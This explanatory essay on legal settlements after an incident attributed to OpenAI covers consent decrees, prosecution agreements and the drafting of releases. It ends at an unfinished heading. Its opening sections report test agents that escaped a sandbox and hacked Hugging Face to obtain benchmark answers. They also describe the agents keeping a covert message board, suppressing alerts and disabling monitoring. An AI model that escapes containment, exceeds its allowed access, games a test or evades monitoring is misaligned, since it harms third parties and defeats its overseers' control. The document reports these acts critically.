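# Settling AI Developer Misconduct: Releases for Past Conduct and Binding Duties for the Future

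## What AI developers are accused of, and what a settlement trades

A settlement ends a legal dispute without a verdict. When a government settles a lawsuit against a company, it usually gives up its claims over the company's past conduct, and the company pays money and makes promises about its future conduct. American authorities have made such settlements with banks and drug makers for decades, and more recently with social media companies. The lawsuits of autumn 2026 could lead to one with a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

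### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could hack. Each AI agent, a program built on a language model that works through a long task by itself, had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access, and reduced its usual safeguards against hacking to see the most the models could do. The agents found flaws in the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

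Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account from August, reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by other improper means but kept attacking Hugging Face, with no gain in score.

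The agents discussed the tasks on a message board that OpenAI never meant to exist. It began in May, when an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages and other agents started using the store to pass messages. In late May an internal team noticed some of this, and also that the agents had internet access OpenAI had not allowed. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained both the board and internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. A plaintiff's lawyer would read that passage closely, because in it OpenAI concedes that someone at the company had seen the warning signs about six weeks before the attack.

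The scale took a while to come out. An independent investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's estimate of two and a half days covers only the time the agents spent inside its systems.

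The known damage was modest by comparison. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question from the civil suits that followed. Those suits are based much more on the damage the agents could have done than on the damage they did.

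### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The account below is his side of the case, and no court has ruled on any of it.

The core allegation in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws and poor oversight, while assuring the public that it tested under strict control. He says hundreds of agents coordinated with one another in an attack that lasted roughly two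 and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into code databases, public information websites, foreign government databases holding health information, and OpenAI's own critical systems.

Bonta makes two further allegations that matter a great deal for any settlement. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. (In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to prevent it.) He also alleges that OpenAI resisted his subpoenas. By his account, it handed over some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to give details of the full set of incidents.

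So the figure of 80 is hard to interpret, because some of those incidents may have come close to July's and others may have been trivial. OpenAI wrote in late July that its review up to then had found nothing else as severe or large as the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders have no way to check.

The two sides also appear to disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. OpenAI has published a different account, in which its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. Even in that account, the alert came eight days after the first takeover of a Hugging Face server.

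California brings two claims against OpenAI. One is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. The other is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. He also wants $2,500 for each violation of the competition statute that he proves at trial, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

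That last sum could vary widely depending on what counts as one violation. Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers. The penalty would be $44 million if a court counted each action, but only $200,000 if it counted just 80 losses of control, a negligible amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot" and says it locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs.

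### Unsafe products, and other defendants

On 14 October, a month before California sued, eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts, on quite different grounds. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought the suits. Their main charge is that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, above all to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of building models that flatter users and mimic human emotion to keep them hooked, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving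 them. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

California's case is about unsafe development, while these eight are mostly about unsafe products, though Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The difference affects what a settlement has to do. People harmed by a chatbot are its users, and they or their families often have the conversations that would prove the harm. Hugging Face was a bystander, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about how it tests its models. Any parent can check whether a company has kept a promise to add parental controls, but almost nobody outside the company can check whether it is keeping test agents off the internet.

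The eight states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as civil penalties and damages. Some states' demands extend beyond chatbots to research. They ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

In November four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the same California competition statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the five has a realistic plan for preventing harm from its systems. Its examples include a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The suit lends some support to Pusateri's point about singling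 out. It also means that private plaintiffs, who do not answer to voters and have their own views about acceptable terms, may negotiate over the same conduct as the states.

### What each side gets from settling

A government that settles gets a result sooner. A trial and appeals can take years, and a judgment in 2029 about how OpenAI ran its tests in 2026 would concern models that no one still used.

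Settling also avoids the risk of losing. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that courts developed for things like blocked roads and foul air, and applying it to software testing is new. Bonta might win, or he might lose after three years with a ruling that nuisance law does not reach AI labs, which would leave every state worse off.

A settlement can also generally include duties that a judge would not impose. A judge who finds a violation can order the company to stop it and repair the harm, but judges are wary of designing a research lab's procedures. OpenAI could, for instance, agree to let an outside engineer read its agents' logs every week. Bonta says his subpoenas failed to get him access to information, so a term like that might be worth more to California than the money.

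A settlement ends the company's dispute with the party that signs. The company can also usually pay without admitting that it broke the law, which matters a lot to a defendant with this many opponents. Nine states have product suits pending, private plaintiffs have filed well over a dozen more, and *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that fifteen attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. If a court found against OpenAI in one case, plaintiffs elsewhere could try to use that finding. A settlement with no admission gives them much less to use. A fixed sum is also easier to plan for than a penalty between $200,000 and $44 million plus a surrender of profits.

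In a large-scale example of this pattern, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and settled claims from nearly every state (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The new duties bound only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI is already asking for industry-wide AI rules, and would presumably push harder for them if it signed a settlement.

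In a settlement, both sides and the public also give something up. If OpenAI and California settled, no court would decide whether OpenAI found out for itself what its agents had done or learned it from the victim.

Four terms recur in any discussion of these deals:

- A **release** is a promise by the suing party to give up specified claims, normally over past conduct. A driver dents a parked car and pays $1,500, and the owner signs a paper giving up any further claim over the dent.
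- An **amnesty** is forgiveness that a law or policy offers to a whole class of wrongdoers, with or without conditions. A tax office might waive the penalties for everyone who files their overdue returns by June. Nobody negotiates, and anyone who qualifies gets it.
- A **forward-looking obligation** is a duty in a settlement that governs what the company does after signing. OpenAI announced in August that it was restricting internet access in its test environments. It can drop that policy whenever it likes. If it put the same policy in a settlement with California, dropping it would be a breach.
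- A **monitor** is an outside person or firm, appointed under a settlement and usually paid by the company, who checks that the company keeps its terms. A security firm that inspected OpenAI's sandboxes every three months and reported the results to Bonta's office would be one.

Trading a release for future obligations creates a timing problem. The company is released from the old claims on the day the deal takes effect, but the government receives what it was promised only gradually, over the following years, when it can no longer use those claims to put pressure on the company. If the promises are vague, nobody checks them, or breaking them costs less than keeping them, the government has given up its claims for little more than publicity.

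There is still a respectable case for forgiveness, because a company that gets nothing in return has little reason to sign a settlement or to be candid. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed, and some will advise publishing less. The opposing worry is that developers will come to treat settlements as a running cost and keep testing as before, paying for an incident every year or two. Both worries are reasonable, and which one proves right depends heavily on how the settlement is drafted. Can forgiving past conduct secure reliable conduct later, and if so, under which terms?

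## Consent decrees, prosecution agreements and private settlements compared

How hard a settlement is to abandon depends largely on its form. Suppose OpenAI promises to keep its test agents off the open internet, and in 2028 an engineer opens a connection to save time. If the promise is in a consent decree, a judge who already has the case can fine the company. If it is in an ordinary contract, the other side may have to file a new lawsuit. If it is in an agreement with federal prosecutors, they can bring or revive a criminal charge, but only if there was a crime to charge, and that requirement is a serious obstacle in cases involving AI developers.

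### Consent decrees

A consent decree (or consent judgment) is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The two sides negotiate it, then ask the judge in their lawsuit to sign it. The judge can refuse but cannot rewrite the terms.

The August settlement with Meta took this form. Bonta and the attorneys general of 28 other states asked a federal judge to enter it. Their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which Meta's lawyers also signed, takes the federal test from a 1990 appeals court ruling, *Sierra Club v. Electronic Controls Design*. Under that test, a court should enter a decree that is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and breaks neither the law nor public policy. Judges look at how the parties reached the deal as well as at its terms, which have to fall within the general scope of the lawsuit and serve the aims of the law behind it.

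The rule about scope could matter a lot in the AI cases. Bonta's complaint is about dangerous agents in a leaky test environment, so a decree on sandboxes and agent logs would fit it. Some of the states that sued over ChatGPT's effect on children also want limits on self-improving models, and a judge might ask what those limits have to do with a chatbot that gave bad medical advice. Iowa could more easily explain the connection because it added a count about OpenAI's testing of agents. A state that wants a particular term in a decree should therefore include the facts that support it in the complaint.

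State courts apply their own versions of the test. Both of Bonta's claims arise under California law, so a state judge would probably handle any decree against OpenAI. The California Supreme Court has held that a judge may reject an agreed judgment that violates public policy or is based on a mistake of law.

In practice judges review these deals lightly, partly because by then nobody is arguing against them. The Meta motion covers fairness in about a page. Its grounds are that the lawyers were experienced, the settlement talks had run for more than two years, the trial had already begun, and the new limits on teenagers' accounts dealt directly with the harms in the complaint. Federal appeals courts have also stopped judges from asking for much more. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup, in part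 because the bank had admitted nothing and Rakoff felt unable to judge a deal without facts. The appeals court overruled Rakoff in 2014, holding that a judge may not require an agency to prove its allegations as a condition of approving a settlement.

Companies usually sign consent decrees without admitting anything. Meta maintained in the joint motion that its conduct had been reasonable and lawful throughout. In exchange for not requiring an admission, the government can get broader relief than a judge could have ordered after a verdict, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). A decree could therefore require weekly inspections of OpenAI's logs.

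If OpenAI then broke the decree, Bonta's office could return to the same judge and show that the company had disobeyed an order, without having to prove its original case. The judge could hold OpenAI in contempt and fine it for each day the breach continued. California law adds a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction issued under its unfair competition statute. But judges punish contempt only where the order clearly forbade the conduct. An order to "keep test agents off the internet" would probably be clear enough, while "use reasonable care in testing" would probably be too vague.

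The Supreme Court wrote in 1975, in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores*, that only the parties can enforce a consent decree, even if they meant it to benefit outsiders. Hugging Face would therefore have no standing to complain about a breach of a California decree unless the decree gave it a role. If a later attorney general lost interest, the decree would still bind OpenAI, but nobody would bring a breach to the judge.

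### Deferred prosecution agreements

In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), federal prosecutors file a criminal charge against a company but ask the judge to put the case on hold, commonly for about three years. In return, the company signs a statement of facts describing what it did, pays a penalty, and promises reforms and cooperation, sometimes under a monitor. If the company meets these terms, prosecutors drop the charge.

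Prosecutors like deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) because convicting a company can hurt people who did nothing wrong. The usual example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it was convicted of destroying records about Enron. Thousands of people lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction only after the collapse. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between 1993 and September 2009. Federal prosecutors signed four in fiscal year 2003 and 38 in 2007.

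American judges have very little say over deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). The Speedy Trial Act sets a deadline for bringing a criminal case to trial, and a judge must approve the pause that a DPA needs. In 2015 Judge Richard Leon refused to approve one for Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, because he thought its DPA was far too lenient. Fokker had reported itself for selling aircraft parts to Iran, Sudan and Burma in breach of US sanctions, and had agreed to an 18-month DPA and $21 million in payments. The appeals court in Washington reversed his decision in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016). It held that a judge may check that a DPA is meant to let the company show good conduct and not to evade the trial deadline, but that prosecutors decide whether the terms are tough enough.

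In *United States v. HSBC* (2017), the appeals court in New York held that a judge cannot supervise a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) without some sign of misconduct by the prosecutors. HSBC had signed a DPA in 2012, as part of a $1.9 billion settlement over money laundering by drug cartels and breaches of sanctions. Judge John Gleeson approved the pause in the prosecution but claimed a continuing power to supervise the agreement, and later ordered the release of the monitor's report after one of the bank's mortgage customers asked for it. The appeals court's ruling kept the report sealed. If OpenAI ever signed a DPA with a monitor, the monitor's findings about its test environments would probably stay secret too, unless the agreement required publication.

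Twelve judges who had handled cases with a deferred prosecution agreement told GAO that they were generally not involved in the agreements. Prosecutors, company representatives, monitors and judges named drawbacks of greater court involvement, such as judges' lack of time, more often than advantages, such as having an independent referee for disputes. This is weak evidence against court review, because most of the people GAO asked would have lost some freedom under it.

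In Britain, Schedule 17 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 requires a prosecutor and a company seeking a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) to go before a judge twice. At a private hearing early in the negotiations, the judge considers whether a DPA is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether the proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. At a second hearing, the judge rules on the finished agreement, which takes effect only if the judge approves it and publishes reasons. Under that system, Judge Leon could have rejected the Fokker deal.

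In the United States, deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) usually let the Justice Department alone decide whether the company has broken the agreement. If it finds a breach, it can take the original charge to trial and use the company's own statement of facts as evidence, which the company has promised not to contradict in most agreements. In Britain, the prosecutor has to persuade a judge that a breach probably occurred, and the judge may then end the DPA or ask the two sides to agree on a remedy.

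For a government that distrusts a company's account of itself, the main advantage of an American deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is the company's confession. A DPA over the July attack could settle, in a statement signed by OpenAI, whether the company's monitoring or Hugging Face detected the intrusion first.

### Non-prosecution agreements

A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) usually has much the same contents as a deferred prosecution agreement, often including the statement of facts, but prosecutors file no charge. It is typically a letter from the prosecutors that the company countersigns. Because there is no court case, no judge is involved and there is no court file where a journalist could find the letter.

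DPAs and NPAs can be hard to trace. The Justice Department had no central record of them before 2009, so GAO's staff compiled a list from copies the department had given Congress, academic papers, three websites and press releases. The department has tracked the agreements since then, but a company in trouble still has good reason to prefer an NPA, which lets it avoid headlines about a criminal charge and truthfully tell customers and lenders that it has not been charged.

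If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can then charge it. They have to build the case from the beginning, though the company has usually agreed not to argue that the time limit for charging has run out. As with a DPA, only the government can enforce the agreement.

### Whether prosecutors could charge an AI company with hacking

Both kinds of prosecution agreement depend on a chargeable crime. A company signs because it fears indictment, and if its lawyers think the charge would fail, they will tell it to refuse. The obvious charge for the Hugging Face attack is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, but that charge fits the facts badly.

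For the act's most relevant offenses, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or knowingly sent code or commands in order to cause damage. One of these offenses covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional, so someone who carelessly lets a program break into a server is not guilty of it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance under which prosecutors should also be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized.

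The July attack clearly involved unauthorized access, but no person intended it. A company can commit a crime only through people who act for it, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The staff who launched the test wrongly believed that the agents were in a closed environment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the attack, the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. His comparison shows a gap in the law, because courts will attribute an employee's criminal intent to the company, but no court has yet treated an AI agent that way. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reduces an appeals court ruling to a similar point, that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law but the person using it might.

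Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said that "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that other legal experts also expect criminal cases to face an extremely high burden. Federal law enforcement leaders do not seem eager to bring such cases. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to senators in September that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said only that the department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

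However, Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone can claim to have been surprised. This argument grows stronger with every incident. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed similar break-ins since July, so anyone who now tests a powerful hacking agent in a poorly sealed environment has fair warning of what may happen.

Kajunju's argument has two weak points. First, knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that these agents are inside that server now. A developer with only the general knowledge is reckless, but the CFAA requires intentional access. Second, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, the Supreme Court reserves that for people who believe a fact is highly probable and take steps to avoid confirming it. A lab that switched off its monitoring to avoid finding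 out would be exposed to liability, but a lab whose monitoring was merely bad probably would not.

The other weak point is timing. Prosecutors would have to rely on what OpenAI knew in early July, before its agents became notorious. The 80 losses of control that Bonta says OpenAI admitted to could become important evidence. If some of them came before July and involved attacks on outside computers, OpenAI was not the surprised first company that Kajunju's argument describes. If they were mostly cases of agents deleting the wrong file, they prove little. Prosecutors could also point to the team that noticed in May that the agents had internet access. Some courts, following a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, let prosecutors add up what different employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. Even that combined knowledge would probably not show that OpenAI intended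 to break into Hugging Face.

Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, drew a comparison for ABC News with a tiger whose owner left the cage unlocked. The comparison describes the developers' position fairly, but it belongs in civil law, where courts have long made owners of dangerous animals pay for the harm the animals do, regardless of the owner's intent. Bonta's nuisance claim fits the comparison much better than a hacking charge would.

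Prosecutors can sometimes find a different crime in the same events. The Justice Department's 2021 DPA with Boeing, which it later accused the company of breaking, rested on a charge that Boeing had conspired to deceive federal aviation regulators about the 737 MAX. Nobody charged Boeing with building an unsafe plane. If an AI developer lied to federal officials about an incident or destroyed records of one, prosecutors could bring an ordinary charge. No prosecutor has publicly accused OpenAI of doing either. But the Boeing case suggests that a DPA with an AI company is most likely to come from this kind of charge, which gives such companies another reason to tell the truth after an accident.

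### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator of an AI agent would face criminal and civil liability if it knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or losses. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

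The bill's test for developers is its radical part. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since ExploitGym existed to measure that ability. A case under the bill would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable, which is a question for engineers and does not involve anyone's state of mind. "Should have known" is a standard from accident law and is unusual in a serious criminal statute. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and the industry will probably fight hardest against prison terms for ordinary carelessness.

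If the bill passed, federal prosecutors would have a credible charge to defer, which would make DPAs and NPAs with AI developers realistic. State attorneys general, who now have to stretch doctrines like nuisance, would have a statute written for these cases. The bill could not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish acts that were not crimes when they were committed. Any prosecution agreement over July's events has to rest on the law as it stood then.

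Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help even in future cases, since such laws should not depend on a particular technology. Ohm wants to go further than the senators in some respects. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting people sue developers directly when an agent's cyberattack harms them, and making developers pay for any serious injuries or deaths it causes, whether or not they were careless. The CFAA already lets some victims sue, but only over conduct that violates the act, so the problem of intent remains.

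The bill has not become law, and early reports disagree on whether the senators had formally introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) called the legislation "upcoming" and noted that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley's own press release, which Targeted News Service carried, used the word "announced". The bill does not appear to have moved since. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors would have to start again in the next Congress.

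### Administrative consent orders

A regulator can settle a case without going to court or alleging a crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has done so with technology companies for years. Its staff draft a complaint and an order, and the company signs an agreement giving up its right to contest them. The commissioners vote to accept the agreement, publish it for 30 days of public comment, and then vote to make the order final. The order usually lasts 20 years. No judge reviews the settlement, and the company ordinarily admits only the facts that give the FTC authority over it.

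Some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the FTC could treat agents' hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice and fine the developers. But for a first violation of the general ban on such practices, the FTC can usually obtain only an order. If the company breaks that order, the FTC can ask a federal court for more than $50,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately. If OpenAI left its test agents connected to the internet for a year, and a court treated that as a single continuing breach, the penalty would be roughly $18 million. Courts and the FTC can also count violations in ways that lead to larger penalties, as in 2019, when Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking an earlier order.

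An FTC order depends on the commission's interest in enforcing it, and the commissioners can reopen it. A consent decree is somewhat safer from changes because a judge must approve them. But the FTC can act quickly without anyone's permission. It could put an order on testing practices in place while the first state lawsuit was still in discovery.

### Ordinary settlement contracts

Most lawsuits that settle end in an ordinary contract in which the plaintiff drops the case and the defendant pays, makes promises, or both. A judge normally reviews the terms only in special cases such as class actions, where the settlement binds people who did not negotiate it. The parties can keep the terms secret and rarely admit wrongdoing.

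When one side breaches a private settlement of a federal lawsuit, the other normally has to bring a new suit in state court, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994). Kokkonen, an insurance agent, had sued Guardian Life for ending their business relationship. The two settled during the trial, and the judge signed an order dismissing the case that did not mention the settlement. They then disagreed over whether Kokkonen had to return certain files, and the judge granted Guardian Life's request to enforce the settlement. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the judge had no power to do so, because the dismissal had ended the case and breaking the settlement was just a breach of contract.

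The Court also explained how to avoid this. The parties can have the dismissal order include either the settlement's terms or a line in which the judge keeps jurisdiction over the agreement. A breach then violates that order, and the dispute goes back to the judge who issued it. In California's state courts, the judge can likewise keep jurisdiction if the parties ask before the case ends. This step is easy to forget, and forgetting it could delay a plaintiff by a year or more.

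Even in the right court, a contract is a poor way to enforce a safety promise. The standard remedy for breach is money to cover the other side's loss. If OpenAI broke a promise by connecting its test agents to the internet and no harm followed, the plaintiff would have no provable loss. It could rely on a penalty fixed in the contract, or ask for an order making OpenAI keep its promise, though courts treat such orders as exceptional in contract cases. This matters for the four advocacy groups now suing five AI developers if anyone offers them a private settlement.

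Parties can also combine the forms. In the Meta case, the states and the company made their detailed settlement agreement part of the consent decree, so a breach of the agreement is also a breach of a court order. That seems to be the best model available to Bonta. A DPA would reveal more of the facts, but it needs a federal prosecutor with a good charge, and there appears to be neither at present.

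| Form | Who must agree | What a judge reviews | Does the company admit facts? | Who can enforce | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | Both sides and the judge | Whether the deal is fair, reasonable, equitable and lawful | Rarely | The parties, through the court | Contempt: fines and further orders |
| DPA, United States | Prosecutors and the company; a judge approves the pause | Whether the pause is a genuine chance to show good conduct | Usually, in a statement of facts | The Justice Department | Trial on the charge already filed |
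| DPA, United Kingdom | Prosecutors, the company and the judge | Whether the deal serves justice and its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate | A statement of facts, with no formal guilty plea | Prosecutors, through the court | A remedy the judge invites the two sides to agree, or an end to the DPA and a possible trial |
| NPA, United States | Prosecutors and the company | Nothing | Often | The Justice Department | A new criminal charge |
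| Administrative consent order (FTC) | The commissioners and the company | Nothing, unless the FTC later sues over a breach | Rarely | The FTC or the Justice Department, in federal court | Penalties for each violation, or each day of it |
| Ordinary contract | The parties | Usually nothing | Rarely | The parties | A new lawsuit, unless the first court kept jurisdiction |

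## How a release of past claims is drafted

In any of these forms, the company is mostly paying for the release, and a few words in it can determine whether a government may sue over an incident that nobody has discovered yet. The drafters have to settle who gives up claims, who benefits, which claims and what period the release covers, and whether it includes unknown claims. They usually list some claims that survive, called carve-outs. Sometimes they add a covenant not to sue, which is a promise not to bring certain claims and can cover future conduct as well as past.

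The consent decree that Meta signed with state attorneys general in August 2026 has all of these parts. It is the most likely template for a deal with OpenAI, because Bonta's office led that case too.

### Who signed the Meta decree, and what it cost

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August, seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Meta settled eight days later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the decree the day she received it, although the court's calendar had allowed two weeks for responses.

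Fifty-one attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, gave the release, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). Only 33 states had brought the 2023 federal case, so a state could join the settlement without having been part of that lawsuit. Florida and New Mexico stayed out and kept all their claims. Texas made its own agreement with Meta.

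The release protects Meta and its parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, along with their officers, directors, employees and insurers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. If California gave OpenAI the same wording, the state would also give up its civil claims against any executive who had ignored a warning about the sandbox.

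Press reports gave different totals for the deal because they counted different parts of it. Meta owes the 51 attorneys general up to $16.7 billion for the child-safety claims. Adding $459 million for older claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, gives the $17.1 billion that several attorneys general announced. Texas gets between $1.05 billion and $1.335 billion. The $18 billion in Meta's own announcement appears to be the sum of the child-safety and Texas maximums, without Cambridge Analytica.

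According to Meta (2026), about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion is firm and will be paid in yearly installments over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on what Meta's competitors do and may never be paid. In *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, Gioino (2026) reported that $12.1 billion was guaranteed. That figure matches the firm part if you leave out Texas and include Cambridge Analytica.

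### Claims nobody knows about

The states gave up all claims, known and unknown, that arose from the conduct they had alleged: misleading the public about the platforms' risks, building features that made minors use them compulsively, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. If an employee leaked a 2021 memo next year showing that Meta knew a feature kept teenagers awake, the settling states could not sue over what it revealed. They could still sue if the memo showed that Meta had fixed advertising prices with a competitor, because the case did not involve price fixing.

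Companies insist on including unknown claims because otherwise each newly discovered document could lead to another lawsuit. Under section 1542 of California's Civil Code, however, a general release does not by default cover claims that the person signing did not know about or suspect, if knowing would have materially changed the deal. Lawyers for the paying side therefore ask for an express waiver of section 1542, a request so routine that few people negotiate over it.

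A government settling with an AI developer should negotiate the wording of the release. By the time the states settled with Meta, they had been suing for almost three years and had started presenting their evidence to a jury, so they had a fair idea of what they were giving up. Bonta sued OpenAI only in November, and by his account the company has withheld the details of its losses of control. If he agreed to the Meta wording in early 2027, he would be releasing claims over incidents that only OpenAI could describe.

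A broad complaint helps a state justify broad duties in a consent decree, but the state also gives up more claims if the release covers whatever "arises from" the alleged conduct. Bonta accuses OpenAI of running a dangerous testing program over many months, and nearly any incident from that program would arguably fall within his allegations.

Drafters also have to choose a cutoff date, which is usually the day the deal takes effect. A cutoff date works less well for conduct that continues than for a single event like a break-in. A developer might train a model in 2026, settle in 2027 and still be selling the model in 2028, when it harms someone. The developer would argue that the harm resulted from past training, and the state would argue that it resulted from a new sale of a dangerous product. The release should state whether it covers such harm, because a judge might otherwise misread what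 the parties intended.

### What the states kept

The Meta agreement excludes criminal liability and claims under antitrust and securities law from its release. None of these was part of the lawsuit, so the states had no evidence for estimating their value. A state that gave up a prosecution in exchange for a civil payment would also appear to be selling immunity.

The agreement also does not release the claims of private individuals, schools and school districts, which were worth a lot. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reported in May, when Meta settled with one district, that the plaintiffs' lawyers still represented 1,200 others. Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general therefore left it still facing many other plaintiffs.

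Those plaintiffs may even benefit from the decree. ComplexDiscovery points out that the records Meta produces for its independent auditor could become evidence in their lawsuits. An AI developer would have the same worry. If OpenAI had to document every escape from a test environment, Hugging Face's lawyers would ask for the documents, and OpenAI would want the settlement to keep them confidential, even though that secrecy would be a loss to the public.

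### A promise about future data

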